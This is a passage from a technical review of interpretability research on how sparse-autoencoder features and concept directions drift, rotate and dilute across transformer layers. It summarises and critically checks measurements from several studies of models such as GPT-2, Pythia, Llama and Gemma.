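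Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, compared the features of GPT-2 small across layers. They used a separate autoencoder with 24,576 features for each layer and recorded each feature's activity on 10 million tokens. They counted a feature as passed through if its activity had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the activity of a feature in the next layer. Many features met this threshold, including one for panic and anxiety that had close counterparts throughout the first six layers. But at each layer more than half of the features had no such counterpart, and in the later layers about 80% had none.

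The correlation only compares when two features are active, so even perfectly correlated features can have different directions. The 0.95 threshold is also strict, and more features would pass a lower one.

A feature with no match in the next layer might still be in the stream if that layer's autoencoder failed to learn it. Balcells and colleagues checked by taking the part of the state that the autoencoder couldn't reconstruct and projecting it onto the feature's direction. They found no sign of the feature there and suggest that such features may have split or merged. Some of their examples fit this. A feature for mentions of Estonia appears at layer 2 and is almost never active unless two layer 1 features are also active, one for Baltic countries and one for Estonian names. Another layer 2 feature responds to the word "evidence" in law, economics and science, and a related one at layer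 4 responds only to evidence in court.

Separate autoencoders for each layer can divide the same content into features differently, which would make it harder to match features between layers. Lawson and colleagues avoided this problem by training one autoencoder on the states from all layers, giving them a shared dictionary. Most features were active at several layers over the whole sample, but for a single token, a feature was usually active at only one layer. They had expected a feature to switch on at some layer and stay on for that token. The spread over layers for one token was 1 to 10% of the spread for the same feature across tokens.

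Part of this may come from the autoencoder keeping only the 32 largest activations for each state. A modest change in the state can therefore replace one of these features with another. Dilution could remove a feature that was barely among the 32, but at a few percent per layer it is too slow to explain why so many features last for only one layer.

They also tested whether layers use different coordinates. The tuned lens uses a learned linear map and a constant shift for each layer to translate that layer's states into those of the final layer. If the states differed mainly in their coordinates, translating them first should have kept features active over more layers. It did so modestly for single tokens, but over the whole sample, features stayed active over fewer layers. A fixed change of coordinates at each layer therefore explains little of the drift, as one would expect if the skip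 connections keep all layers in one basis.

Features matched across layers may have no causal link, and causally linked features may point in different directions. In *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*, Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) examined the step from layer 7 to layer 8 in Pythia-160M. They trained separate autoencoders on the state after layer 7, the output of layer 8's MLP and the state after layer 8. Then they searched for triples in which a feature of the layer 7 state and a feature of the MLP output together predict a feature of the layer 8 state. To test a triple, they removed its MLP feature from the MLP output and counted the effect as strong if the layer 8 feature changed by at least two of its standard deviations.

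Of 262,735 triples, 38,125 had a strong effect. In 88% of these, the new feature's direction had a cosine below 0.7 with both the old feature and the write feature, and in 62% both cosines were below 0.4. Typically the cosine was near zero with the old feature and moderate with the write feature. The old feature still matters, because in a separate test on 4,096 high-ranking pairs, removing it strongly changed the write feature in 92% of them.

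So much of what this MLP does is respond to one direction by adding another, as most single neurons do. But the 88% is a share of triples, not of features that turn, because several triples can have the same new feature. The search also favours features that change, because its score rises when the old feature and the write feature predict more together than separately. A feature that the skip connection carries forward scores about zero.

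The pattern was weaker in Gemma-3-4B, where Droste and colleagues tested only the 30,000 highest-ranking triples for one layer. The new feature's cosines with the old feature and with the write feature were both below 0.7 in 54% of the strong cases, and both below 0.4 in 19%. Ranking the candidates only by the cosine with the write feature recovered 68% of the strong cases, while ranking them only by the cosine with the old feature recovered 14%. The new feature often points roughly in the direction the MLP wrote, and rarely in the direction of the old feature.

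### Concept directions

Henry made the largest set of measurements on concept directions, covering 17 concepts, among them negation, sarcasm, deception and urgency, in 29 base models of up to 14 billion parameters. For each concept and layer, he computed a separation score, the length of the concept vector divided by the typical spread of the states within each set of texts. The score rises and falls with depth, and he divided the whole network into zones at the low points between peaks, with an average of 2.21 zones per concept and model. In 113 of the 493 concept-model pairs, the network formed a single zone, so the comparison between the zone's entry and exit spans the entire network.

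The cosine between the directions at entry and exit averaged 0.285, with a median of 0.292. It was below 0.5 in 91.5% of the combinations and below 0.1 in 15.4%. Averages for single models ranged from 0.103 in GPT-2 small to 0.489 in Qwen2.5-3B. The sharpest turn at a single layer had an average cosine of about 0.62, or 52 degrees, compared with the 29 degrees per layer Oskin measured in small GPT-2-type models.

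Directions change less after a zone, but they still change. The direction at the end of a zone had a mean cosine of 0.828 with the direction one layer later, excluding the last zone of every network. Including those last zones raises the mean to 0.906, but there Henry's formula compares the final layer with itself. He didn't measure how much of the direction remains at the output.

The mean cosine of 0.285 depends on how the zones are cut. Shorter zones tend to have higher cosines, with a correlation of −0.53 between cosine and number of layers, because the direction has fewer layers in which to turn. The cuts depend on default settings in Henry's software, and he hasn't tested how sensitive the results are to them. He also averaged within each combination first, whereas pooling all zones would have given a mean of 0.342. The sharpest turn at a single layer hardly depends on zone length,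 so it is better evidence that directions turn quickly.

The work is also a preprint by one independent researcher, and its second version, from August 2026, withdrew several claims made in the first, from May. The most important withdrawn claim was that the layer just after a zone is an especially good place to intervene on a concept. When Henry re-ran the original design, removing the concept direction at those layers beat a control in 94.5% of cases, but the control used fewer and shallower sites. When he matched the number and depth of sites, the figure fell to 53.3%, about chance. Henry also withdrew a claim that Meta's OPT models turn concept directions less than other models do, because they turn them slightly more. One of the 17 concepts had inverted labels on about 72% of its text pairs, which he has since corrected. The withdrawals don't affect the low entry-to-exit cosines, but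 nobody appears to have replicated those at this scale.

Kocielnik and colleagues found a similar drift in four newer chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The absolute cosine between a risk-taking direction and its counterpart two layers away was about 0.5, and at eight layers apart it was close to the value for random vectors. These figures fit a steady drift. If successive turns go in unrelated directions, a cosine of 0.5 over two layers means a turn of about 45 degrees per layer, and eight layers at that rate would leave a cosine of 0.06.

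If each layer turned a concept vector by 45 degrees only by adding a perpendicular vector, the added vector would have to be as long as the concept vector itself. The concept vector would then become 41% longer at every layer and 16 times as long after eight, which is much faster than states usually grow. The layers probably also remove part of the old vector. To turn it by 45 degrees without lengthening it, a layer has to cancel 29% of it and add a perpendicular vector 71% as long as the original.

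One of their directions drifted little, keeping a cosine of 0.4 to 0.5 even between layers 14 to 16 apart. They built it by asking the model to adopt a bold or a cautious personality and averaging the states over its whole responses, whereas most of the other directions came from the last token of a prompt. Averaging over many tokens reduces the effect of any single position, which might give a steadier direction, but nobody has tested this. The personality prompts also differ in content from the texts used to build the other directions, which could explain some of the difference.

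The single directions drifted, but the relations among them were much more stable. Kocielnik and colleagues compared nine methods of building a direction, grouped into families by the kind of text or choice each method uses. When two directions were compared at the same layer, their families explained 60% of the variation in their cosine, while depth added only 4.5% and the model 0.6%. At every depth, directions that change what the model reports about its risk-taking were nearly perpendicular to directions that change its choices. Comparing two directions at each layer and then averaging the cosines is better than averaging each direction over layers first, which gave results that differed by a factor of about eight.

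### Why the measurements disagree

| What researchers compared | Distance | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| States, after subtracting the mean | one layer | fairly similar, more so in larger models | Lawson and colleagues |
| When features are active | one layer | more than half without a close match | Balcells and colleagues |
| Directions of causally linked features | one layer | 88% of strong links have low cosines | Droste and colleagues |
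| Concept directions | one zone | mean cosine 0.285 | Henry |
| Risk-taking directions | two layers | cosine about 0.5 | Kocielnik and colleagues |

Some of the disagreement comes from how many layers apart the comparisons are. With 2.21 zones per network, a zone in a 24-layer model spans about eleven layers. If neighbouring states had a cosine as high as 0.9 and each layer turned the state in a new direction, states eleven layers apart would have a cosine of 0.31. Distance can't be the whole explanation, because concept directions also turn quickly over one or two layers.

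The more important difference is how much weight each measurement gives a single concept. After the mean is subtracted, a state contains everything that distinguishes its token from the average one, and the cosine weights each distinction by its squared length. If 95% of the squared length stays the same from one layer to the next and the other 5% turns by a right angle, the cosine between the states is still 0.95. Token identity and position could plausibly make up much of the part that persists. A concept vector represents only one distinction, so it can turn a long way while the state barely changes.

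If this is right, how similar states are needn't predict how well concepts persist, and some evidence suggests it doesn't. States were more similar in larger models, but Henry found no steady trend in concept persistence with size. Within Qwen2.5, the mean cosine rose from 0.403 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.489 at 3 billion, then fell to 0.326 at 14 billion. The comparison is rough because deeper models can have longer zones.

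Feature-matching results depend heavily on what researchers look for. A chain such as the one for panic includes only features that were matched from layer to layer. If half of all features found a match at each layer, independently of earlier matches, only about 3% would last through five layers. Real chains are probably more common than that, since a feature that has lasted several layers is likely to last another, but the well-matched examples still make the average feature look more stable than it is. The triples of Droste and colleagues have the opposite bias, because their score favours features that a layer changes. The results of Balcells and colleagues are better for estimating how many features persist, though they come from one small, old model and a strict threshold.

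Noise in the early estimates can explain some of the low cosines between concept directions. To measure the noise, Henry split each concept's texts in half and compared the directions from the two halves. Their mean cosine was 0.970 across seven models, but he ran this test only at the layer where the two sets of texts separate best. The estimate may be worse at the entry to a zone, where the concept vector may be short.

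How much worse would it have to be? If two independent estimates of a direction agree with cosine $R$, each has a cosine of about $\sqrt{R}$ with the true direction. Independent noise at both ends of the zone therefore gives, approximately,

$$\cos_{\text{measured}} \approx \cos_{\text{true}} \cdot \sqrt{R_{\text{entry}}\,R_{\text{exit}}}$$

Estimates at the exit agree with a cosine of 0.97, so noise alone could lower the cosine between the two layers to 0.285 only if estimates at the entry agreed at about 0.08, which would make them nearly useless. If they agreed at 0.5, which is already poor, the true cosine between the layers would be about 0.41. This correction probably attributes too much of the drift to noise, because Henry used the same texts at both layers and the skip connection carries some of the same noise from one to the other, which raises the measured cosine. Noise may therefore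 account for a modest part of the drift in most models.

In Gemma-2-2B, however, estimates from the two halves of the data agreed at only 0.760 even at the best layer, although a linear probe could still detect the concepts almost perfectly. Henry attributes this to differences between matched texts that spread over many more axes in this model (effectively 20 to 78, against 3 to 14 in other families), so the average difference needs about 15 times as many pairs to become equally stable. A low cosine between layers in Gemma 2 may therefore come more from noise in the estimate than from a change in the concept's direction.

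That leaves the possibility that a concept direction turns because its ingredients change. Up to the autoencoder's error, the concept vector is a sum over features,

$$v_\ell \approx \sum_k \Delta f_k\, d_k$$

where $d_k$ is the direction of feature $k$ and $\Delta f_k$ is the difference in its average activity between texts with and without the concept. Suppose that two features at right angles contribute 3 and 1 at one layer, and 1 and 3 several layers later. The cosine between the two concept directions is 0.6, although both features are still present and neither has turned. A general feature for "evidence" that gives way to one for evidence in court would have a similar effect, this time by replacement. In GPT-2 small, replacement must matter a good deal if more than half of the features lack a close match at the next layer. Henry expects that his directions are weighted sums of such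 features, but tracking the weights of one concept through the layers would be the direct test.

If the weights changed separately for every concept, the angles between concepts should change too. Kocielnik and colleagues found stable right angles between families, but this is weak evidence on the question because unrelated vectors in thousands of dimensions stay nearly perpendicular either way. Their results within families are more informative. Directions from the same family became more alike over the first half of the network and then stayed about equally alike, even though most of them were drifting away from their own earlier versions, so they must have been drifting together. This could happen because a layer rotates the whole space, or because members of a family share a set of changing features, which is plausible when the methods use similar texts. Telling these explanations apart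 requires measuring what a layer does to many unrelated directions at once.

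## How much of each layer's action is rotation

To test whether concept directions drift because the whole space rotates, researchers need to estimate how a layer changes any direction, and the estimate can't use the concepts being tested. They either fit a single matrix that maps many states before the layer to the states after it, or differentiate the layer to find how its output responds to a small change in its input.

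### Fitting a rotation between two layers

The orthogonal Procrustes fit finds the rotation that best carries one set of vectors onto another. Put the states of many tokens at one layer into the rows of a matrix $X$, put the states of the same tokens at a later layer into the rows of $Y$, and subtract each layer's mean. The best rotation $R$ then has an exact formula:

$$\min_{R^\top R = I}\lVert XR - Y\rVert_F,\qquad X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top,\qquad R = UV^\top$$

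The middle equation is the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along perpendicular axes and a second rotation (reflections count as rotations here). The fit keeps the two rotations and discards the stretch. As a control, Oskin inserted a known rotation between two layers of a network, and the fit captured the whole change.

In a space with many dimensions, a fitted rotation can look large and still mean little. Bhattacharya and Kolli, whose work Oskin summarizes, applied the same fit to six instruction-tuned models and found that the part of the change that no rotation explains peaks at the last transition. They cautioned that their rotations might be about as large as those between unrelated coordinate systems. Two unrelated rotations in $d$ dimensions differ by a Frobenius norm of about $\sqrt{2d}$, which is 39 for $d=768$. A 29-degree turn differs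 from no turn by only 13.9.

### Concept directions that turn together

Oskin trained nine models with the architecture of GPT-2 small (12 layers and 768 coordinates) on about 8.9 billion tokens of web text, changing only the random seed between runs. Five runs produced usable models. He left the other four out of the averages because they predicted text worse and had abnormal states. In one of those four, the states in the early layers varied along only a few directions.

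For each pair of neighbouring layers, he fitted a rotation to about 250,000 token states and applied it to concept directions not used in the fit. The rotated directions matched the actual ones at the next layer with an $R^2$ of 0.93, where 1 would be a perfect match. Leaving the directions unchanged gave 0.76. The directions turned by about 29 degrees per layer.

These numbers are consistent. If a unit vector turns by an angle $\theta$, the squared distance between its old and new positions is $2(1-\cos\theta)$, which is 0.25 for 29 degrees, so predicting no change should give an $R^2$ of about 0.75. By the same formula, an $R^2$ of 0.93 leaves a typical error of about 15 degrees per layer. The shared rotation removes about 70% of the squared error left by predicting no change, and the remaining error is stretching, noise or movement specific to each concept.

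Most of the turning in these models is thus common to the whole space. It also depends little on the input: a single rotation per transition kept 98 to 99% of its agreement on other texts. The turning does not bring the concepts closer to the output. The angle between the states and the read-out barely changes through the early and middle layers, while the concept directions turn within a part of the space that has little effect on the read-out.

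If a direction turned 29 degrees per layer, each time in an unrelated plane, the cosine between the first and last layers would be 0.23 after eleven transitions. Henry's average for GPT-2 small was 0.103, even though his spans were no longer than the whole network, so his directions turned faster. His estimates include what is specific to each concept as well as what is shared across concepts.

The task doesn't seem to determine which directions represent a concept in the middle layers. Oskin aligned two of his models by their read-outs and compared their concept directions layer by layer. The two sets were 89.7 degrees apart on average. A random orientation gave 91.4 degrees, and repeated measurements of one model gave about 20. Each network can therefore learn its own directions, although the skip connections keep all its layers in one basis.

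### How asymmetric the linear response is

The linear response $A$ produces net rotation through its antisymmetric part. Oskin found that this part makes up 0.675 to 0.687 of $A$, compared with 0.706 for a random matrix. These must be ratios of Frobenius norms, because the antisymmetric part of a random matrix holds half of the summed squared entries, and the square root of a half is 0.707. Squaring the ratios for $A$ gives an antisymmetric share of 46 to 47%. A single neuron that writes at about 75 degrees to the direction it reads would have the same share.

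The layers respond almost as asymmetrically as arbitrary matrices do, but how far they turn a direction also depends on the size of $A$, since a tiny $A$ can be just as asymmetric as a large one. In the two-dimensional formula $\tan\theta = t/(1+s)$, a 29-degree turn requires an antisymmetric entry $t$ of 0.55 if the layer neither reinforces nor erases its input on average ($s=0$). If the layer halves its input ($s=-0.5$), a $t$ of 0.28 is enough.

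Some of the 29 degrees could be stretching that the fit mistakes for rotation. Consider a layer with the symmetric response

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.3 \\ 0.3 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

which stretches along one diagonal, shrinks along the other and produces no net rotation. If the states vary equally in all directions, the Procrustes fit finds no rotation. But if their standard deviation is four times as large along the first coordinate as along the second, most states lie near the first axis. The layer turns that axis by 17 degrees, and the fit returns a rotation of 15 degrees.

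Real states vary much more in some directions than in others. In the early and middle layers of these models, they vary as if they had about 24 equally active dimensions instead of 768. If the concept directions lie mostly within those dimensions, a stretch could move them together and leave the angles between them almost unchanged. Stretching probably doesn't explain the whole turn, because the antisymmetric share is large, but the measurements don't separate stretching from rotation.

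The asymmetry also depends on the distribution of states a layer receives. Oskin measured a cosine of 0.44 between the linear response and the layer's average Jacobian on real states, and 0.98 on artificial Gaussian states with the same mean and covariance, where the two matrices should coincide. Switching to the Gaussian states rotated the antisymmetric part of $A$ by about 65 degrees but left it 82% as large. The shape of the real distribution therefore mainly affects which way the concepts turn, and much less how far. Elsewhere in the paper, Oskin attributes most of the turn to the gap between the two matrices, but this result doesn't support that, because the antisymmetric part kept most of its size when the gap nearly closed.

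Attention contributes about equally to the turn at every depth, while the MLPs contribute more with depth. How much more is unclear, because the paper's table and text disagree. The table shows the MLP contribution growing about fourfold from the first transition to the last, but the text gives a rise from a fifth of attention's contribution to several times attention's contribution. With attention constant, a fourfold rise from a fifth would bring the MLPs to only about 80% of attention's contribution. The contributions of the two sublayers don't add up to the layer's turn, so growing MLP contributions need not mean that later layers turn concepts further. Oskin states that the turn is largest where concepts form and smaller where the model writes its answer.

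### Why rotation explains so little of a whole state

Other results in the same paper seem to contradict a shared rotation. Between layers 8 and 11, the best single rotation captures only 0.38 of the change in whole states, and 64% of the final state is at right angles to anything a rotation of the earlier state could supply. Between layers 1 and 6, the corresponding figures are 0.33 and 81%. Oskin also fitted separate rotations for 44 common token types, in case only some tokens rotated cleanly. The best candidates, mostly function words and punctuation, averaged 0.20. He concludes that these networks do not rotate states at any depth.

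The contradiction is partly a matter of wording, because a pre-norm layer turns a vector by adding new content to it. Adding a perpendicular vector 55% as long as the concept vector turns it by 29 degrees. The added vector is entirely new content, but if the same antisymmetric matrix produces it for every concept vector, the result is still a shared rotation.

Rotation can't be the whole answer. Successive rotations combine into a single rotation, so if the layers only rotated the states, a fit over several layers would be as good as a fit over one. The errors that Oskin found for concept directions are too small to explain the gap, since an $R^2$ of 0.93 compounds to about 0.80 over three transitions and about 0.70 over five. Norm growth, which a rotation can't reproduce, doesn't explain it either. The states became 1.74 times as long between layers 8 and 11, which alone would lower the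 fit's $R^2$ by only about 0.18.

The most likely reason is that a token's whole state includes token-specific content, much of which cancels in a concept vector because the vector is an average over many texts. A token's state receives content from other positions and from MLP neurons that respond to its particular combination of features, and no fixed matrix acting on the old state can predict all of that. The concept vector mostly reflects what the layer does to every state alike. On this reading, each layer adds a great deal of new content to the token's state and also rotates the content already there.

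*Through the Looking Glass*, a later paper by the same author, measures the size of the common part with a different fit. It predicts each layer's write from the incoming state with a fixed linear map, and tests the map at positions left out of the fit. For the median layer, the map accounted for 74% of the write, and a map restricted to a rotation accounted for 63%. These percentages are square roots of ratios of squared lengths, so the shares of squared length are about 55% and 40%. The score is also generous, because it measures only how much of the real write lies along the predicted direction and ignores errors in the predicted length.

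Hewitt's view that a layer's write is not linear in any useful sense therefore looks too strong for these models, though nearly half of the squared length remains unexplained. The non-rotational part of the map was about three times as large in the first layer as in the others, so a rotation is a poor description of the first layer's effect on concepts.

When the paper replaced a single layer's output with the map's prediction at the position being read, the model produced the same token in a median of 92% of cases. This alone doesn't show that the map captures what the layer does, because Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark, whom Oskin cites, found that language models keep 72 to 95% of their prediction accuracy when a layer is missing or swapped with its neighbour. To show that, the replacement has to work better than deleting the layer in the same model.

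### Eigenvalues of the Jacobian

A fitted map describes how a layer transforms typical states. The layer's Jacobian, which is the identity plus the derivative of the block's update, describes how the layer transforms a small change to one state. Adding a steering vector is closer to the second case.

An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector whose direction the matrix leaves unchanged, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches it. In a plane that the matrix rotates, no vector keeps its direction, and the eigenvalues are a pair of complex numbers $a \pm bi$. The matrix stretches vectors in that plane by $\sqrt{a^2+b^2}$ and turns them by the angle whose tangent is $b/a$. The earlier matrix $I+K$, which turned every vector by 16.7 degrees, has eigenvalues $1 \pm 0.3i$.

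Fernando and Guitchounts computed exact Jacobians for every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B (an open model from the Allen Institute for AI) and Google's Gemma 4 E4B. They averaged each layer's Jacobian over the last tokens of 1,000 Wikipedia excerpts. About 98% of the eigenvalues came in complex pairs, which they take as evidence that the layers route information through rotations at every depth. But a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix of independent random entries has only about 51 real eigenvalues on average, so nearly 99% of its eigenvalues are complex, and adding the identity doesn't change that. The share of complex eigenvalues therefore isn't a measure of how much a layer rotates its input.

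Their other measure, self-alignment, is more informative. Every matrix has a set of perpendicular input directions that it maps to perpendicular output directions, stretching each by its own factor. Fernando and Guitchounts took the 64 input directions that a layer stretches most and measured how much of the corresponding output directions lies in the space those inputs span. A symmetric matrix scores 1, and a matrix whose strongest inputs and outputs are unrelated scores about 0.016.

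| Model | Early layers | Middle layers | Late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B, untrained | 0.64 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| OLMo 3 7B, trained | 0.43 | 0.65 | 0.86 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.56 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 0.005 | 0.06 | 0.66 |

The score rises with depth in all three trained models, which Fernando and Guitchounts describe as a change from rotation-dominated early layers to nearly symmetric late ones. "Rotation-dominated" is loose, because a layer that only turned every direction by 29 degrees would typically score about 0.77. A score of 0.07 means that the layer responds most strongly to one set of directions and writes its response into an almost unrelated set. A concept direction that overlaps with the first set would turn sharply, but others might hardly move.

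The late layers are nearly symmetric mainly because the identity outweighs the block. With the identity removed, the block's self-alignment in Llama stayed below about 0.20 at every layer. The ratio of the block's norm to that of the whole Jacobian fell from 0.963 in the early layers to 0.518 in the late ones. If a block neither reinforces nor erases on average, a ratio $\rho$ means that a typical small change has a cosine of about $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ with what it becomes one layer later, which is a turn of about 74 degrees in the early layers and 31 in the late ones. The early figure is rough because a few strongly stretched directions make up much of the norm there. A late layer can therefore look nearly symmetric and still turn a single direction by about 30 degrees.

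### What training adds

OLMo's developers published checkpoints from throughout its training, including the random starting weights, so Fernando and Guitchounts could separate the effect of training from that of the architecture. At the start, nearly every layer beyond the first few was almost symmetric. Training lowered the symmetry score from 0.95 to 0.65 in the middle layers and from 0.98 to 0.86 in the late layers. The learned weights therefore produce most of the turning. The architecture alone would leave small changes pointing in nearly the same direction, consistent with what Murphy and Brostow found for whole stacks of random layers.

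The first layer is an exception. Its score before training was 0.016, the value for unrelated inputs and outputs, and it alone lowers the untrained early average from 0.79 to 0.64. This is probably because the embedding is short compared with what the first layer adds to it, so the identity can't dominate yet. The comparison also covers only one model. Trained OLMo scores much higher than Llama or Gemma in the early and middle layers, so training doesn't lead every model to the same geometry.

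The strongest outputs of one layer were no more aligned with the strongest inputs of the next than chance would predict in Llama and Gemma. In OLMo, the alignment for the blocks' own responses averaged 3.8 times chance but never exceeded 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. These results support treating the rotations in successive layers as unrelated when estimating drift over many layers, at least for the directions that layers amplify most.

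Small changes that enter at the first layer end up in only a few directions by the last, whichever way they originally pointed. Fernando and Guitchounts multiplied the Jacobians of all layers and computed the effective number of directions that remain, weighting each by its share of the squared stretch. In Llama, the product of all 32 Jacobians has 6.7 effective directions, while the last layer's Jacobian alone has about 436. The product for OLMo has about 326 before training and about 42 after.

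These Jacobians leave out attention mixing because the researchers passed each last-token state through the block without the rest of the text. Each attention head therefore gave that token its full attention weight, which overstates the head's response to its own position. The Jacobian and the linear response are also different matrices, as Oskin's cosine of 0.44 shows, so self-alignment scores can't be converted into his 29 degrees per layer.

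### Following an injected vector through thirteen layers

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, measured directly where an added vector ends up, with the full text in place. They used Gemma 2 9B, which they had fine-tuned to report whether someone had added a vector to its residual stream. They added concept vectors after layer 28 of 42 at the last token of the prompt, and subtracted the unsteered state from the steered one at layer 41. Then they fitted a map from each added vector $v$ to the difference $\Delta$ that it produced:

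$$\Delta \approx A v + b$$

where $A$ here is a matrix for the whole stretch of layers and $b$ is a constant vector. Fitted on 140 concepts, the map predicted the direction of $\Delta$ for 28 others with a cosine of 0.85. Rescaling $v$ without turning it gave 0.44. The added vector has therefore turned a long way by layer 41, at a rate of about 20 degrees per layer if the turns are unrelated.

The gap between 0.85 and 0.44 was presented as evidence of rotation. It shows that the direction changes predictably, but the matrix has over 12 million entries and was fitted to only 140 examples, so the result can't distinguish a rotation from other linear maps. Much of the change is convergence. Fonseca Rivera and Africa found that the differences for separate concepts move gradually toward one shared direction, with their average cosine to it rising from about 0.2 at layer 28 to 0.75 at layer 41.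 A rotation preserves the angles between vectors, so it could not bring them together.

The shared direction also makes the comparison with simpler maps harder to interpret. The best constant prediction for $\Delta$ is its average over the training concepts, which is also the definition of the shared direction. A constant alone should therefore score about 0.75 on new concepts, but its reported score is 0.31. The two analyses may have used different settings. If 0.75 is the right baseline, the matrix raises the score by about 0.10, to 0.85, rather than by 0.54.

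Adding the predicted difference directly at layer 41 made the model report an injection with probability 0.503, compared with 0.502 when the vector was added at layer 28 as usual. Adding the original vector at layer 41 gave 0.326, slightly below the 0.348 for an unsteered model. The later layers therefore respond to the transformed vector and hardly at all to its original direction.

This movement was almost as predictable without fine-tuning. With the fine-tuned weights switched off, a similar map still predicted the difference with a cosine of 0.79, against 0.83 with them on in the same comparison. But fine-tuning did change where the layers carry an added vector, since the difference predicted for the original model did not trigger a report in the fine-tuned one.

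## What happens when a running model is edited

The vector that Fonseca Rivera and Africa injected affected the model through the direction the layers had turned it to, and had almost no effect through its original direction. Geometric measurements alone wouldn't have shown this, because a vector can turn or become a smaller share of the activation without affecting the model's predictions. To test whether such changes matter, researchers edit the activations while the model processes a text, keeping the weights frozen, and record how much worse its predictions become. They usually measure this by the loss, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. Perplexity is $e$ raised to the loss. A perplexity of 20 means the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

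### Hiding old writes from later layers

If norm growth diluted old content until it no longer mattered, layers would work about as well without it. The effective layer horizon is the smallest number of recent layers whose writes are enough to keep the model's output about the same. Joseph Miller (UFO-101 on GitHub) looked for such a horizon in GPT-2 XL in 2024. In the input to every sublayer and to the read-out, he replaced each write older than a chosen number of layers with its average at that token position over 100 text excerpts of up to 100 tokens. The average keeps what the texts have in common, such as information about position, and removes nearly everything that distinguishes them, including most concepts.

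The intact model had a loss of 3.14, and replacing every write raised it to nearly 9. As the horizon lengthened, the loss fell smoothly towards 3.14, most steeply between 10 and 25 layers. GPT-2 small seemed too small to have a horizon. In the larger model, writes more than ten layers old clearly still matter, but they matter less with age. At the measured growth rate of 1.045, a vector that stays in the stream keeps 64% of its share of the norm after 10 layers and 33% after 25, so a gradual fade is about what we would expect from dilution.

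Dilution isn't the only explanation. A layer may not respond to an old write because a more recent layer has already copied or used its content. The test also gets weaker as the horizon grows. For example, a horizon of 25 leaves layer 20's input unchanged. In a 48-layer model, a horizon of 10 hides 62% of all pairs of an earlier and a later layer, while a horizon of 25 hides only 22%. Some of the recovery therefore comes from the edit being milder. Averaging the old writes also shortens the state, so normalization gives the recent writes more weight than usual. A more specific test of dilution would lengthen an old vector until it regained its original share and check whether later layers respond to it again.

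### Changing only the length or only the direction of a state

Scaling a whole state also tests dilution. In a pre-norm model, scaling doesn't change what the next layer writes, but it does change the size of that write relative to the existing content. For example, shortening a state by a fifth dilutes its content about as much as five layers of norm growth in GPT-2 XL.

Vardhan and Teja (2026), in *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations*, compared such scaling with rotation in Pythia-410M, a 24-layer model with LayerNorm. At every token and at each of layers 8 to 15, they moved the state by a fixed distance. Either they lengthened or shortened it at random, or they turned it in a random direction and kept its length. States in these layers are typically 15 to 25 units long. The table gives the size of each change for a state of length 20, along with the measured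 increase in loss from 4.11:

| Distance moved | Change in length | Or turn | Loss increase, length only | Loss increase, direction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 3° | 0.009 | 0.368 |
| 5 | 25% | 14° | 0.70 | 3.76 |
| 10 | 50% | 29° | 3.26 | 7.06 |

At the smallest edit distance, changing the activation's direction did 43 times as much damage as changing its length. Pre-norm layers should produce a gap like this because they discard the length of their input. Changing the length must therefore do its damage by altering the balance between what is already in the residual stream and what later layers add. An error of 5% in that balance has little effect, even when repeated over eight layers, but an error of 25% does substantial damage.

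A repair test supports this reading. Vardhan and Teja reran the scaled model, but gave the sublayers in layers 8 to 15 the normalized inputs from an undamaged run. Those sublayers should then have produced their normal writes, yet 70% of the extra loss remained. The stream must therefore have carried the normal writes to layer 16 in the wrong proportions.

Oskin's models turn their concept directions by about 29 degrees at every layer and still predict text well, so the larger damage from rotation doesn't show that turning is harmful in itself. Training presumably adapts the later layers to the models' usual turn, but not to a random one.

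On a grammar test, scaling did more damage than turning. The model had to give a higher probability to a sentence like "the cats sleep" than to "the cats sleeps". The intact model chose correctly in 89.5% of pairs, compared with 87.9% after turns of distance 5 and 69.1% after scaling by the same distance. Vardhan and Teja suggest that the norm encodes how deep a word sits in the sentence's grammatical tree, but the correlation between norm and depth was only 0.14, which accounts for 2% of the variation. Accuracy fell surprisingly little after turning, given that the model's loss had nearly doubled. The two sentences differ in a single word, so damage common to both may largely cancel in the comparison.

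The norm carries a little grammatical information. A probe that predicted a word's part of speech was right 30% of the time from the norm alone, 81.6% from the direction alone and 82.3% from the full state. Chance was 17%.

The gap between turning and scaling was larger in Pythia-1.4B and also appeared in OPT-1.3B, but it reversed in TinyLlama-1.1B, which uses RMSNorm. There, small changes in length did about five times as much damage as turns. Vardhan and Teja suspect that the type of normalization caused the reversal, but RMSNorm discards length just as LayerNorm does, so the algebra doesn't explain it. Another possible cause is the length of the states. In the comparison of five sampled layers, Llama's states were much shorter than Pythia's. If TinyLlama's are too, a change of 1 or 2 units that shortens a state could remove much of its old content.

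*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* reports edits at a single layer, about 12% of the way through each of ten instruction-tuned models with 7 to 120 billion parameters. The paper separates a few directions, those of the predicted token and those along which prompts differ most, from a remainder with thousands of dimensions. Halving the remainder changed the next-token distribution by 0.047 nats, a unit for the difference between two probability distributions. Scrambling the remainder's direction without changing its length changed the distribution by 2.846 nats.

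Halving old content dilutes it as much as 16 layers of growth in GPT-2 XL, so a model can tolerate a large one-off dilution early on, at least when predicting the next token. The effect added up over longer continuations, and only 39% remained identical to the originals after halving and 6% after scrambling. Scrambling is also the larger edit, moving the old content by about 1.4 times its length, compared with 0.5 times for halving.

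The same paper contains evidence that later layers can restore a direction. When the edit turned the component along the few most variable directions by about 102 degrees early in the network, that component was back within 2 degrees of normal by the second-to-last layer in all seven models without expert routing. If new writes had only diluted the error, the component would have had to grow more than thirtyfold. The largest norm growth in the models compared earlier was 21-fold, so the later layers probably rebuilt the component from other information or cancelled the error. A direction can apparently persist because layers keep recomputing it, even after an edit has destroyed the earlier copy.

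### Steering with the angle and the norm set separately

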